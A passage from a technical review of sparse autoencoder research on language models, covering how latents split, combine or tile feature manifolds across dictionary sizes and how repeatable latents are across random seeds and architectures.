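Bussmann and Leask call their threshold of 0.7 somewhat arbitrary. It is roughly the point where insertions go from mostly lowering the error to mostly raising it. It is also close to 0.707, the cosine of 45 degrees, above which two vectors are closer to parallel than to perpendicular. Because they chose the threshold partly by looking at the insertion results, some of the agreement between the two tests follows from that choice.

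For the Gemma Scope SAEs, adding latents went from lowering the error to raising it at a maximum cosine of about 0.4. A latent with a maximum cosine of 0.5 therefore counts as novel in GPT-2 but as a reconstruction latent in Gemma, so the shares of novel latents in the two models are not comparable.

*Stitching Sparse Autoencoders of Different Sizes*, a workshop version of the work, describes novel and reconstruction latents as two distinct categories. The maximum cosines in GPT-2 look less clear-cut, with a cluster of very similar latents and a long tail of less similar ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review of the wider field, objects that the threshold cuts through a continuous distribution. The "make sure" latent would be novel at a threshold of either 0.4 or 0.7, but a latent with a maximum cosine of 0.65 would be novel only at 0.7, so its label is mostly a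 convention.

A low maximum cosine doesn't guarantee new information either. A latent that mixes three perpendicular directions equally has a cosine of 0.58 with each, so it would count as novel at a threshold of 0.7 even if the smaller SAE could reconstruct it by activating three latents.

In *Where You Measure Decides What You Measure*, Noël (2026) matched latents between two Gemma Scope SAEs and found that even very similar pairs often activated most strongly on different tokens. Their effects may still be much the same. Noël also trained six SAEs from the same starting weights, and most of the apparent differences in a latent's effect disappeared when Noël measured it on the same token in every SAE.

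### What a lower error proves

Stitching shows that the smaller SAEs are incomplete. GPT-2's activations contain information that the 768-latent SAE fails to reconstruct, and latents from the larger SAE supply some of it. This conclusion doesn't depend on the threshold, because the evidence is the drop in reconstruction error. Later in the path, adding novel latents kept lowering the error at each size up to the last step, which suggests the same of the larger SAEs.

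However, a latent can add missing information without adding a new concept. Suppose a small SAE divides the circle into two tiles, from 0 to 180 degrees and from 180 to 360, with decoder directions at 90 and 270 degrees. The three-tile SAE has a latent that points to 180 degrees. Its cosine with both of these directions is 0, so it counts as clearly novel under the threshold rule. Inserting it into the two-tile SAE also lowers the error, because that SAE barely reconstructs points near 180 degrees. Yet the new latent represents only part of the same circle, around a boundary between the two original tiles.

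Finer divisions can lower the loss even where the data have no finer structure. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* describes an experiment by Makelov and colleagues with artificial data from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A randomly constructed dictionary with 1,000 latents had a lower total loss than the best possible dictionary with two, for sparsity penalties up to a weight of about 7. In GPT-2, the same researchers found one binary property spread over at least ten latents. These latents were active on small, mostly separate sets of prompts, and the sets had no recognisable meaning.

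If larger SAEs often divide up what smaller ones already cover, they may find far fewer new features than their size suggests. Michaud and colleagues model how an SAE allocates latents to features. They assume that the i-th most common feature has frequency proportional to 1/i^(1+α), and that the loss on a feature with n latents is proportional to 1/n^β. When β is small, adding latents to a feature manifold keeps lowering the loss on it even after it already has many.

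When β is larger than α in this model, the number of features found grows in proportion to dictionary size. When β is smaller, most new latents go to common manifolds, and the number of features found per latent falls towards zero as the dictionary grows. In one simulation with a single manifold and many simple features, an SAE with 100 million latents found only 3 million features. Michaud and colleagues could not say whether real SAEs behave like this, because they did not know α or β for a real network.

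### Weekdays and years in GPT-2

A larger dictionary may also move the divisions between its latents closer to real boundaries. The blog post *Calendar feature geometry in GPT-2 layer 8 residual stream* examines date latents in the same GPT-2 SAEs. The smallest SAE has one latent for all days of the week. The largest has ten, of which seven respond to a single day each and three to every day. Single-day latents from SAEs of different sizes form clusters, so the boundaries between days are fairly consistent across sizes. This is expected if the days are separate states, as Gupta and colleagues found in Llama. The three latents that respond to every day also show that specific latents need not replace general ones completely.

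The latents for calendar years are less orderly. Only the largest SAEs have more than a few latents for single years between 1950 and 2020. Most latents cover a range of years, and some respond to the beginnings and ends of decades. When plotted together, the latents follow a curve in roughly chronological order. They are the date latents in GPT-2 that come closest to the tiles on the circle.

The post doesn't test whether the boundaries between these ranges are arbitrary. Some boundaries could follow decades, and how often each year appears in the training text could also affect them. Recent years tend to have their own latents, while earlier years share a latent with their neighbours. This arrangement would lower the loss if recent years are more common in the text. Frequency could explain why some ranges are wider than others, but a range of a given width could still start in either 1961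 or 1963.

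## Do the latents of a large dictionary break down into smaller parts?

Stitching did not settle whether a latent in a larger SAE that resembles several latents in a smaller one is a combination of them. Leask and colleagues tested this idea with a meta-SAE, which is trained on the decoder directions of another SAE instead of a network's activation vectors. It reconstructs each direction as a sum of a few directions from a smaller dictionary of meta-latents. They argue that if a few meta-latents can reconstruct the direction for Albert Einstein, the Einstein latent is not atomic.

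### Rebuilding 49,152 latents from 2,304 parts

A BatchTopK meta-SAE with 2,304 meta-latents was trained on the decoder directions of the GPT-2 SAE with 49,152 latents. On average, four meta-latents are active per latent, so each meta-latent is active on about 85 latents. The training set is tiny by SAE standards, and the meta-SAE went through it 2,000 times.

Many of the breakdowns are easy to interpret. The Einstein latent breaks down into meta-latents for scientists, famous people, astronomy, German things, electricity and words that start with a capital E. The rugby latent has meta-latents for sports, Ireland and words that start with R. Others are odder. The latent for the Android operating system has meta-latents for mobile phones and operating systems, but also for Californian cities.

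The meta-SAE explained 55.47% of the variance of the decoder directions. The best four of 2,304 random directions would capture only about 5% of another random direction in GPT-2's 768 dimensions, though training would raise this somewhat. The latents therefore share a good deal of structure, but almost half of the variance is unexplained. If the decoder directions average out to roughly zero, 55% corresponds to a cosine of about 0.74 between a direction and its reconstruction, or an angle of 42 degrees. This is only just enough for the two to count as the same latent under the usual 0.7 rule. The unexplained part of the Einstein latent could be something specific to Einstein, or further parts that did not fit into four meta-latents.

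To test whether meta-latents are related in meaning to the latents they make up, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, write descriptions of both. The model was then given the descriptions of one latent's active meta-latents and asked to pick that latent out of five. It was right for 73% of 1,000 latents, against 20% by chance. This is good evidence that the meanings are related, but the four wrong answers were random latents, so a rough match of topic was often enough. A harder test would use similar latents as wrong answers, such as Edison and Newton when the right answer is Einstein. The test is also slightly circular, because GPT-4o-mini described each meta-latent from the latents on which that meta-latent was active, which could include the right answer.

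Leask and colleagues also found that the meta-latents resemble the latents of an ordinary SAE of about the same size. When they replaced each meta-latent's direction with the most similar direction from such an SAE and retrained the meta-SAE's encoder, the reconstruction became only slightly worse. They conclude that the latents of large SAEs are often combinations of the latents of small ones.

### Why sparsity rewards combinations

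They attribute this to the sparsity penalty, which favours one latent for a blue square over separate latents for its colour and shape. Suppose "blue" and "square" are perpendicular directions of length 1 and a blue square is their sum. Two basic latents need activations of 1 each, a total of 2. One combined latent needs an activation of √2, or about 1.41, so an L1 penalty falls by 29% with no loss of accuracy. A TopK SAE has no such penalty, but a combined latent frees one of the k active latents to represent something else.

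Combinations take up more of the dictionary, however. Ten colours and ten shapes need 20 latents if each colour and each shape has its own, or 100 if each colour-shape pair does, so latents for combinations should become more common as dictionaries grow.

Leask and colleagues cite evidence from toy models, tiny networks whose features the researchers choose. In one experiment, a network stored four features in two dimensions. The features came in two sets of two, like two colours and two shapes, and every input contained one from each set. SAEs trained on the network's activations mostly learned the pairs, even when the two features varied in strength independently. This may be reasonable, because features that never occur alone are hardly separate in the data. But when three quarters of the inputs contained a single feature, the SAEs did not reliably find the single features.

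Changing the training objective also changes how well latents break down into smaller parts. In *Learning Multi-Level Features with Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, Bussmann, Nabeshima and colleagues (2025) trained SAEs whose dictionaries nest inside one another. Each smaller dictionary must reconstruct the activations on its own, which pushes it to keep general latents. For each SAE, the researchers then trained a meta-SAE a quarter of its size, again with four meta-latents active on average. At the largest dictionary size, 36,864 latents, the meta-SAEs explained 55% of the variance in the decoder directions of the ordinary BatchTopK SAE and 42% for the Matryoshka SAE. In the ordinary SAEs, the latents shared more structure as dictionary size grew, as the composition account predicts.

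Even so, the Einstein latent is more like a latent for commas than one for blue squares. Einstein is always a scientist and always German-born, just as a comma is always a punctuation mark, whereas colour and shape vary independently. Bussmann and colleagues point out that when a dictionary has separate latents for commas, full stops and question marks but none for punctuation in general, the direction of each latent includes the punctuation direction. A meta-SAE can then recover "punctuation mark" as a shared part. This is useful if later layers of the network respond to punctuation in general, but the decoder directions don't show whether they do.

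### A circle also breaks down

A combined latent saves just as much when the two axes are not separate concepts. Suppose a point lies on a circle of radius 1, halfway between two perpendicular decoder directions. The two latents need activations of 0.71 each, a total of 1.41, while a third latent pointing straight at the point needs only 1, which is again a saving of 29%. Dalili and Mahdavi (2026) prove a more general result in *Subspace-Aware Sparse Autoencoders for Effective Mechanistic Interpretability*. If a feature fills a sphere in a subspace of two or more dimensions, and one latent per dimension already spans the subspace, then adding a latent in any other direction within it lowers the L1-regularised loss, as long as the penalty is not too strong. The proof assumes the best possible activations for each input and does not cover TopK.

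Dalili and Mahdavi tested TopK SAEs on artificial data with known subspaces and counted how many latents made up 90% of the SAE's contribution to each feature. For features with 16 dimensions, the count was about 32 when 64 latents could be active at once and about 647 when only 32 could. For features with four dimensions, it stayed near eight. Tight sparsity can therefore spread a single feature over hundreds of latents, although reconstructions also got worse under the tighter limit.

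Suppose that a large SAE has one latent for each month, with decoder directions evenly spaced around a circle. These directions all lie in the same plane, so a meta-SAE could compress them easily. Four meta-latents that point at January, April, July and October can rebuild all twelve exactly, with at most two active at a time. For example, February is 0.87 times January plus 0.50 times April. This doesn't mean that the concept of February is made of January and April, because meta-latents for February, May, August and November would work just as well, and January would then be a mixture of February and November.

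This dictionary would do very well on the tests Leask and colleagues used. The meta-SAE explains 100% of the variance. A language model given "January" and "April" should have little trouble picking February out of five random latents. The meta-latents would resemble the latents of a small SAE. If the small SAE has four evenly spaced latents for the same circle, then wherever the cut points are, every meta-latent lies within 45 degrees of one of them, so their cosine similarity is at least 0.707.

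The match could be even easier in real dictionaries. Bhalla and colleagues describe a form of tiling they call dilution, in which a group of latents covers each patch of a manifold in parallel. Many of these latents would be near copies of each other, which a meta-SAE could compress.

The Einstein latent is still more naturally read as a combination than as a tile, because "German" and "scientist" do not look like neighbouring positions on a curve. But the overall figures, 55% and 73%, mix both kinds of latent, so they can't be used to estimate how many latents are combinations.

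Leask and colleagues do not report running the whole procedure, as a control, on artificial activations that contain manifolds but no combinations of separate concepts. If a meta-SAE explained about as much variance there as in GPT-2, the GPT-2 figure would be weak evidence that the latents combine separate concepts.

Real text allows a more direct check. If a latent combines two concepts, each should also occur without the other, and their strengths should vary independently. If latents instead tile a circle of fixed radius, such as the months of the year, the strengths can't vary independently, so between January and April more of one always means less of the other. Counting the dimensions that a family of latents spans would also help. A hundred latents that tile a flat circle span two dimensions, while a hundred latents for the combinations of ten colours and ten shapes span 19. The count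 alone is not decisive, because a manifold that bends through more dimensions also spans more of them.

### Which dictionary contains the parts?

Leask and colleagues treat the large SAE's latents as the compounds. In *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026) argue instead that latents in small SAEs are "molecules" that split into stable atoms as dictionaries grow. They trained TopK SAEs with 512 to 131,072 latents on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. They then wrote the decoder directions of smaller SAEs as sums of directions from the largest.

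In the SAE with 4,096 latents, one latent responded to mathematical transformations, electrical transformers and the Transformers toy franchise. The largest SAE had more specific latents for these. This mixture differs from a blue square because each input contains one of the concepts rather than all of them. The geometry looks the same in both cases, as it does for February. A direction between two others can represent both concepts, either one, or something in between, and a meta-SAE can't distinguish these meanings because its only input is the direction.

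Peng and colleagues also found more stability than one might expect from the composition account. About 70% of the directions in the 4,096-latent SAEs had a counterpart with a cosine of at least 0.7 in every larger SAE. Some general latents weakened and then returned. For example, the best latent for words starting with "a" became less accurate as the dictionary grew, because latents for "ab", "ap" and "as" fired on many of those words instead, but it recovered in the largest SAEs. In the 2,048-latent SAE, the direction for "ab" was roughly 0.85 times the largest SAE's "ab" direction plus 0.36 times its "a" direction.

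The dip disappeared when Peng and colleagues let the smaller SAEs use as many latents at once as the largest ones. They suspect that feature splitting mostly comes from overly tight sparsity. Differences in sparsity might explain part of the disagreement with Leask and colleagues, whose larger GPT-2 SAEs had only slightly more latents active at once than the smaller ones. Peng and colleagues had allowed 32 in the smaller SAEs and up to 128 in the larger ones. The two studies also used different networks, so the comparison is loose.

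Their decomposition has the same weakness as the meta-SAE, though. It uses the largest SAE as the standard, and that SAE could contain combinations or tiles of its own. They offer the molecular account only as an illustration and have not tested it systematically.

### Training against decomposability

If decomposable latents are a fault, an SAE could learn to avoid them. Levinson (2026), in *MetaSAEs*, trained an SAE and a meta-SAE side by side and penalised the SAE for every latent that the meta-SAE could rebuild. For a latent with decoder direction dᵢ and reconstruction d̂ᵢ, the penalty is

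qᵢ = exp(−‖dᵢ − d̂ᵢ‖² / τ)

The value of qᵢ is 1 if the reconstruction is perfect and falls as the error grows, at a rate set by τ. The SAE's loss includes the average of qᵢ over all latents, weighted by μ. Training alternates between ten steps for the SAE, with the meta-SAE held fixed, and five steps for the meta-SAE to adapt to the new decoder directions.

Levinson tested this on GPT-2 Large, with 20,480 latents and 1,800 meta-latents, and compared the results with an SAE trained alone. The main measure was co-occurrence, the average strength of the correlation between two latents being active on the same tokens. With τ at 1, the changes were:

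| Penalty weight μ | Co-occurrence | Reconstruction error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | −3.8% | +3.5% |
| 0.3 | −7.5% | +9.3% |
| 1.0 | +2.8% | +19.6% |

The middle setting was the best of the nine that Levinson tried. Replacing GPT-2's real activations with the SAE's reconstructions raised prediction loss by 3.1% at this setting, compared with 2.5% for the SAE trained alone. Descriptions of the latents became slightly more reliable. In a test where a language model uses a latent's description to tell a real example from an altered one, the mean score rose by 7.6%, from 0.230 to 0.248, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, though only 51.6% of matched latents improved.

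The 7.5% reduction may also be an overestimate. The baseline SAE had an average co-occurrence of 0.00227, but four other SAEs trained alone averaged about 0.00215. If Levinson measured them all the same way, the reduction relative to those four is only about 2%.

On Gemma 2 9B, the same setting raised the description score by 8.6%, but the SAEs had not finished training and the co-occurrence results were mixed.

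The examples are better described as separating meanings than as breaking up combinations. In GPT-2 Large, a latent for "too" was replaced by one for excess, as in "too hot", and another for "also", as in "me too". In Gemma, one latent for "cookies" covered both baking and web browsers, while the jointly trained SAE had a separate latent for each. None of the examples shows a latent like "blue square" separating into a colour and a shape.

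With the strongest penalty, co-occurrence rose at every value of τ. Levinson suggests that a penalty this strong forces directions apart even where their shared geometry reflects real structure in the data. Feature manifolds are one example. The twelve month directions are easy to rebuild because the network arranges the months in a plane, and pushing the latents out of that plane would make them worse at representing months.

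### Atomic for what purpose?

Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Rethinking SAE Evaluation*, object that researchers use criteria such as atomicity without first saying what the latents are for. They define a unit as atomic relative to an explanation if the explanation credits it directly for the network's output, without breaking it down further at the chosen level of detail. By this definition, an "Einstein" latent can be atomic in an account of how a model answers questions about physicists but not in an account of how it represents nationality. A meta-SAE could decompose the latent in both cases, so decomposability alone would not be a fault.

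They also question averages that weight every latent equally, as Levinson's do. Across the hundreds of SAEs they evaluated, each with thousands of latents, the ten most frequently active latents supplied a median of 7.8% of the total activation on an input. The latents that contributed most were also harder to interpret and more redundant than the rest. The average may therefore improve slightly without any improvement in the latents that matter most to an explanation.

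Researchers could interpret groups of latents instead of seeking atomic ones, which would suit manifolds. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) warns that this has a drawback, because in the main uses of SAEs researchers label latents, steer with them and switch them off one at a time. If only the group has a meaning, the label on one of its latents can mislead. Someone who switches off the February latent to remove the concept of months will leave the latents for the other eleven months in place.

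## How many latents return when only the random seed changes?

Even SAEs of the same size often learn different latents. SAEs with the same design and number of latents, trained on the same network from different seeds, have shared between 30% and 94% of their latents. These percentages are averages, and individual latents vary widely, with some returning in almost every run and others in almost none.

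### From two seeds to nine

In January 2025, Paulo and Belrose reported that two TopK SAEs trained identically except for their starting weights shared 42% of their latents. Each SAE had 32,768 latents and was trained on 8 billion tokens of text to reconstruct the output of Pythia 160M's sixth MLP, the part of a layer that processes each token separately. The 42% comes from a strict matching rule that covers the encoder as well as the decoder. On Llama 3 8B, a model about fifty times larger, two SAEs with 131,072 latents shared only 30%.

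The first figure is somewhat uncertain. EleutherAI, the research group to which Paulo and Belrose belong, reported 53% in an earlier blog post for what appears to be the same set-up and rule. Paulo and Belrose don't explain the change in their later paper.

Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more SAEs on Pythia, making nine in total. Taking each SAE in turn as the base, they found that about 35% of its latents had no counterpart in any of the other eight. If every latent had the same 42% chance of returning in each run, only 0.58⁸, or about 1.3%, would be missing from all eight. The latents must therefore differ greatly in how often they return. If 35% never return, the other 65% must return in about two thirds of the runs on average to give 42% overall.

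The number of latents found in only one SAE fell slowly as Paulo and Belrose added seeds. A power law that levels off above zero fitted the decline much better than one that falls to zero. This suggests some latents would stay unmatched even with more seeds, although nine runs are too few to estimate how many.

They also varied the training settings on Pythia. The overlap between seeds fell when they increased the dictionary size or the number of latents active at once, and rose with longer training. They conclude that SAEs seem to diverge as they grow. If larger dictionaries were approaching a canonical set, one would expect the overlap to rise with size.

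Paulo and Belrose doubt that feature absorption is the main cause of the disagreement between seeds. In absorption, a general latent fails to activate on some inputs because a more specific latent already includes its information. For example, a latent for words that start with L may not activate on "lion" because the latent for "lion" already includes the first letter. The EleutherAI post suggested that SAEs from different seeds might absorb different concepts, but absorption gets worse with longer training and when fewer latents are active at once, whereas the disagreement between seeds shrank in both cases. Paulo and Belrose also found no absorption in their own SAEs, though the available test was not designed for SAEs on MLP outputs.

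### Orphan latents with clear meanings

To check whether orphan latents are failures of training whose directions mean nothing, Paulo and Belrose had Llama 3.1 70B write a description of each latent. The model then used the description to decide which of 200 text passages, half of which activated the latent, had done so. The average score was 0.72, where guessing would give 0.5. Latents that returned in more SAEs had higher scores on average, but a significant fraction of the latents found in only one SAE also scored well.

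One such latent responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases, and its description scored 0.865. Its assigned partner in the other SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 with it and responded to short groups of characters inside longer words. Another latent responded to definite articles and other common words in legal language. Its description scored 0.91, and its best match had a cosine similarity of 0.27. Paulo and Belrose picked these examples for having a good description in one SAE and a poor one in the other, so they don't show how common such orphans are.

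When an interpretable latent appears under one seed but not another, one possible reading is that any single SAE misses a number of interpretable features. But an SAE that lacks a latent for country names in citations may still reconstruct those tokens well, perhaps by combining a latent for legal citations with one for abbreviations. A clear description shows that a latent picks out a recognisable set of inputs, but other ways of dividing the same inputs could be just as recognisable.

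### Ninety-six SAEs on GPT-2

A latent's chance of returning is hard to estimate from nine seeds. Gerasimov and colleagues trained 96 TopK SAEs on layer 7 of GPT-2's residual stream, using a billion tokens of web text for each. Each SAE had 16,384 latents, with 64 active at once.

A latent's probability of reappearing in each of the other 95 SAEs was about 0.75 on average. This is also the expected share of latents found in a single other SAE, so it is the figure to compare with results from two seeds. The distribution has a large peak near 1 and a smaller one near 0. About 52% of the latents were stable (returning in at least 95% of the other SAEs) and about 10% were unstable (returning in at most 5%). Elsewhere in the paper, the figures for the same layer and dictionary size are 45% stable and 8% unstable, so these shares could be off by several percentage points.

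That leaves around 40% of the latents between the two cut-offs. Given the overall average, their mean return rate must be roughly 60%. Many of them lie just below the 95% cut-off, but the stable and unstable groups are still best seen as the two ends of a range. Most of the results below compare only these two groups.

### What the unstable latents respond to

Unstable latents activate less often than stable ones, on an average of 0.18% of tokens compared with 0.44%. Given the number of latents in each group, about 3 of the 64 latents active on a typical token are unstable and about 38 are stable. A researcher who looks at the active latents on a random token will therefore see a far smaller share of unstable latents than one who picks latents from the dictionary at random.

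Paulo and Belrose found that on Pythia, the most frequently active latents had counterparts in all eight other SAEs and the rarest had none. But many latents with no counterparts were active more often than some with counterparts in all eight, so low frequency is a poor way to identify an unstable latent.

A lack of training examples is also unlikely to explain why some latents are unstable. The average unstable latent in GPT-2 is active on 0.18% of tokens, so it would have been active about 1.8 million times over the billion tokens used in training.

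Stable and unstable latents differ more clearly in what they respond to. Gerasimov and colleagues had a language model describe the latents and kept the descriptions that predicted activations well. Many unstable latents responded to the spelling of a word, such as "Tor" at its start, "cran" in "cranberries", or the ending "-el". Stable latents more often responded to a word's meaning or its role in a sentence. Examples include latents for reflexive pronouns, words for peace and calmness, and phrases like "so as to".

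| Word in the description | Unstable latents | Stable latents |
|---|---|---|
| "substring" | 38.9% | 11.3% |
| "starting" | 27.6% | 5.2% |
| "phrase" | 4.1% | 32.0% |
| "construction" | 0.8% | 6.0% |

The contrast is strong enough that OpenAI's GPT-5 could sort 100 descriptions into the two groups with 88% accuracy after seeing 100 labelled examples, without being told what the labels meant. Even so, the descriptions of one in nine stable latents included the word "substring", which means that many spelling patterns do return.

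Some of the unstable latents group largely unrelated fragments. One responded to words starting with "wa", "por" or "po", and another to words starting with "Rum", "mist" or "of". This is possibly because text contains more such fragments than the SAE has latents available to represent them separately. Each latent then has to cover several, and the starting weights may decide which ones are grouped together. The grouping would be arbitrary, like the position of a cut point on a manifold, but the fragments need not lie on a continuous curve. Gerasimov and colleagues favour a geometric account, in which unstable latents from different seeds are different bases for the same region of activation space.

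### How much they matter to the network

Gerasimov and colleagues set randomly chosen latents from each group to zero and measured how much worse the SAE's reconstruction became. Because unstable latents are active less often, they removed four for every stable one. Four unstable latents are together active about 1.6 times as often as one stable latent, so the comparison should, if anything, exaggerate the unstable group's importance. Removing unstable latents still lowered the explained variance only slightly, while removing a quarter as many stable ones lowered it substantially.

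The researchers then put the damaged reconstructions back into GPT-2 and measured how well it predicted the next token. Again, removing a large number of unstable latents made predictions only a little worse, and did less harm than removing a much smaller number of stable ones.

This makes the instability less serious for some purposes. The latents that change from seed to seed contribute little to a rough account of what a layer represents, or to a reconstruction that preserves most of the network's behaviour. But the test averages over ordinary text. A latent for words that begin with "Tor" can have almost no effect on the average loss and still matter a great deal on the few tokens where it is active. Some researchers had hoped to list all of a model's features to check, for example, that it would never lie, and for that purpose they could not ignore a latent just because its average effect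 is small.

The experiment also removes latents from one SAE without replacing them, so it measures how much those latents contribute but not whether another SAE represents the same information differently. An unstable latent can have a small effect because it carries little information, or because the SAE has spread a larger piece of information over many latents. Removing many unstable latents together partly addresses this, but a random sample rarely includes a whole related group.

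### More training

Gerasimov and colleagues repeated the GPT-2 experiment with training runs of 10 million to 10 billion tokens. The unstable share fell quickly at first and then levelled off, from between 8% and 10% at one billion tokens to about 8% at 10 billion. The stable share kept rising, but more and more slowly. Longer training therefore seems to help latents that already return fairly often but does little for those that almost never return.

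The plateau is evidence against the idea that unstable latents just need more training. But it comes from one layer, one dictionary size and one value of k, and could differ in other settings.

Stopping training when the reconstruction loss flattens may produce a less repeatable dictionary than the same SAE could have reached with more training. In *Timescale Separation in Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Liu studied a small network trained on arithmetic modulo 113. The reconstruction loss levelled off after 20 passes through the data, but the similarity between TopK dictionaries from different seeds kept rising for more than 1,000 passes. It ended at an average nearest-neighbour cosine of 0.73, compared with about 0.30 for random dictionaries. Liu saw the same pattern in three Pythia models.

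Short training cannot explain why Paulo and Belrose found less agreement than Gerasimov and colleagues, because their SAEs saw eight times as many tokens.

### An untrained GPT-2 as a control

High agreement between seeds could come from the SAE method or the text rather than from what the network has learned. Gerasimov and colleagues tested this by training SAEs in the same way on a GPT-2 with random weights, which has the same structure and receives the same text but has not learned to predict it.

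Few latents were stable in this case. The difference from the trained GPT-2 held over a wide range of cosine thresholds. The stable latents in the trained network must therefore depend on something it acquired in training.

Descriptions written by a language model would not have revealed the difference. Many latents from the random network had descriptions that predicted their activations well, probably because even random weights preserve some information about which word the network is reading. Heap and colleagues (2026) likewise found in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* that high scores for such descriptions don't show that an SAE has recovered features the network learned. They recommend random networks as a routine baseline. Reappearance across seeds does differ between trained and random networks, so it is a useful addition to descriptions,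 but it can't show that a stable latent is one of the network's own units.

### Why the percentages differ

The headline figures come from quite different comparisons:

| Study | Network and site | Latents per SAE | Architecture | Counterpart must match in | Average share with a counterpart |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paulo and Belrose | Pythia 160M, MLP output | 32,768 | TopK | Encoder and decoder | 42% |
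| Paulo and Belrose | Llama 3 8B, MLP output | 131,072 | TopK | Encoder and decoder | 30% |
| Gerasimov and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | 16,384 | TopK | Decoder only | 75% |
| Leask and colleagues | GPT-2, residual stream | Several sizes | ReLU | Decoder only | 94% |

The last two rows use the same network, neighbouring layers and the same matching rule, so they differ mainly in architecture. In direct comparisons, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty are more repeatable across seeds than TopK SAEs.

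The gap between the first row and the third is harder to explain. Gerasimov and colleagues also trained SAEs with 32,768 latents on the residual stream of a close variant of Pythia 160M. At layer 7, 57% of the latents were stable. So on average, at least 54% must have a counterpart in any one other SAE, even if the remaining latents never returned. This is well above 42%, although the network and dictionary size are nearly the same. The rest of the gap could come from the site in the network, the number of latents active at once, or the requirement that the encoders match too.

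The matching rule alone can change a result considerably. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* (2026) reports the average nearest-neighbour cosine, the share of latents whose nearest-neighbour cosine is above 0.7, and the share that pass the stricter test of Paulo and Belrose. Any latent that passes the stricter test also passes the 0.7 threshold. Lowering the cosine threshold increases the number of matches only up to a point. For SAEs with about 131,000 latents, the EleutherAI post dropped the threshold and required only that the encoder and decoder matchings give each latent the same partner, and more than 30% of the latents still failed.

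The reported figure also depends on how the runs are summarised. For the same 96 SAEs, one could correctly report that 52% of latents return almost always, that the average latent returns 75% of the time, or that 90% of latents are not unstable. Similarly, the 42% from Paulo and Belrose is the share of latents found in one other SAE, while 65% were found in at least one of eight.

Dead latents, which never activate, rarely match anything across seeds because training does little to move them towards a meaningful direction. Counting them therefore lowers the overall share of latents that match. Brzozowski and Chung (2026), in *Aligned Training*, found that about 20% of the latents in their standard ReLU SAEs with 4,096 latents were dead. *Stable and Steerable Sparse Autoencoders with Weight Regularization* counts a latent as alive only if its encoder and decoder directions have a cosine similarity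 above 0.1, which removes most dead latents.

The number of active latents, k, has a more regular effect. When Gerasimov and colleagues raised k from 32 to 80 in the GPT-2 SAEs, the share of unstable latents rose from 5.3% to 11.8% and the share of stable ones fell from 62% to 50%. Paulo and Belrose saw a similar trend on Pythia. This may be because a higher k gives the SAE more ways to reconstruct the same input.

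Dictionary size is less predictable. Paulo and Belrose found that larger SAEs agreed less, but this does not hold everywhere. These are the shares of unstable latents in some of the settings that Gerasimov and colleagues tried:

| Network and layer | 16,384 latents | 32,768 latents | 65,536 latents |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, layer 4 | 21.9% | 16.1% | 8.8% |
| GPT-2, layer 10 | 3.1% | 3.5% | 4.0% |
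| Pythia 160M, layer 7 | 6.2% | 9.6% | 46.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 7 | 4.2% | 2.7% | 2.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 | 0.5% | 0.8% | 2.0% |

Quadrupling the dictionary cut the share of unstable latents by more than half at layer 4 of GPT-2, but increased it more than sevenfold, to 46.8%, at layer 7 of Pythia. The Pythia increase is a clear outlier and may have a separate cause, such as dead latents. Without it, the table shows no general tendency for larger dictionaries to differ more between seeds. The decreases at layer 4 of GPT-2 and layer 7 of Gemma 2 fit the idea that a small SAE has to group unrelated fragments together, but the increases in the other three rows do not.

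Repeatability also depends on the layer, the type of activation and the model, so no single percentage can describe it for SAEs in general. In GPT-2 and Gemma 2, unstable latents generally became rarer in later layers. In Pythia, Paulo and Belrose found nearly constant overlap across the middle layers and less overlap in the early layers and the last layer. They also found that latents were more repeatable for MLP outputs than for the residual stream in GPT-2 and SmolLM, another small open model, but not in Pythia.

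### What the seed changed

In both main studies, the seed changed only the SAE's starting weights. Paulo and Belrose trained every SAE on the same data in the same order. Gerasimov and colleagues drew 8,192 activation vectors at random for each training step but gave all 96 SAEs the same ones.

The shared data order probably makes matching easier. Every SAE sees the same examples at the same point in training, so a run of legal texts, say, pushes all of them in a similar direction. Two research groups that train SAEs independently would normally shuffle their data differently, and they may well find less agreement than 42% or 75%. Gerasimov and colleagues used the same training procedure in their control with the random GPT-2, and few latents were stable. A shared order is therefore not enough to produce agreement, though it could still add to it when the network has learned something for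 the SAEs to find.

Earlier work suggests that agreement can survive a change of data. In *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning*, Braun, Taylor and colleagues (2024) trained ReLU SAEs on GPT-2 with seeds that set both the initial weights and the text samples. SAEs trained in the usual way, to reconstruct activations, still learned similar latents. Paulo and Belrose report that agreement exceeded 90% in both this study and that of Leask and colleagues, and note that both used fewer latents than they did. That is barely true of Braun and colleagues' SAEs, which started with 46,080 latents and still had about 26,000 active at layer 6 after training. The ReLU architecture more likely explains the high agreement. Leask and colleagues do not specify whether their seeds changed the data.

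Braun and colleagues also trained SAEs only to preserve GPT-2's output, not to reconstruct its activations. These SAEs learned quite different latents from each seed. When they also trained the SAEs to match the activations in later layers, the latents were again similar across seeds. The seed's effect therefore depends on what the SAE has to reproduce, and many different dictionaries can lead to nearly the same output.

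Results were less encouraging in *SALVE* (2025), where ten autoencoders trained from different starting weights on differently shuffled data each learned a distinct set of latents. None of these studies separates the effect of starting weights from that of data order. Future work could do so by training some SAEs from the same starting weights on differently ordered data, and others from different starting weights on data in the same order.

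The Gemma Scope SAEs share a seed, which may explain why Balagansky and colleagues could match latents across layers so well. Other claims about shared latents based on this collection need the same caution. The two SAEs that Leask and colleagues compared had different dictionary sizes, so their starting weights cannot all have been identical, but some latents may have started with the same weights. Differences between SAEs are easier to interpret, because a shared seed would tend to hide them.

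Brzozowski and Chung describe a similar problem with Archetypal SAEs, which tie each latent to points from the training data to make dictionaries more repeatable. They attribute the reported stability to a shared starting point, obtained by clustering the data, rather than to the design itself.

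## Why do some architectures give more repeatable latents than others?

On GPT-2, ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty give far more repeatable latents than TopK SAEs. *Position* (Song, Muhamed and colleagues, 2025), the first version of their paper on consistency, reports the opposite ranking for two other models and for artificial data. The two sets of results largely agree about TopK and differ mostly on how repeatable ReLU latents are.

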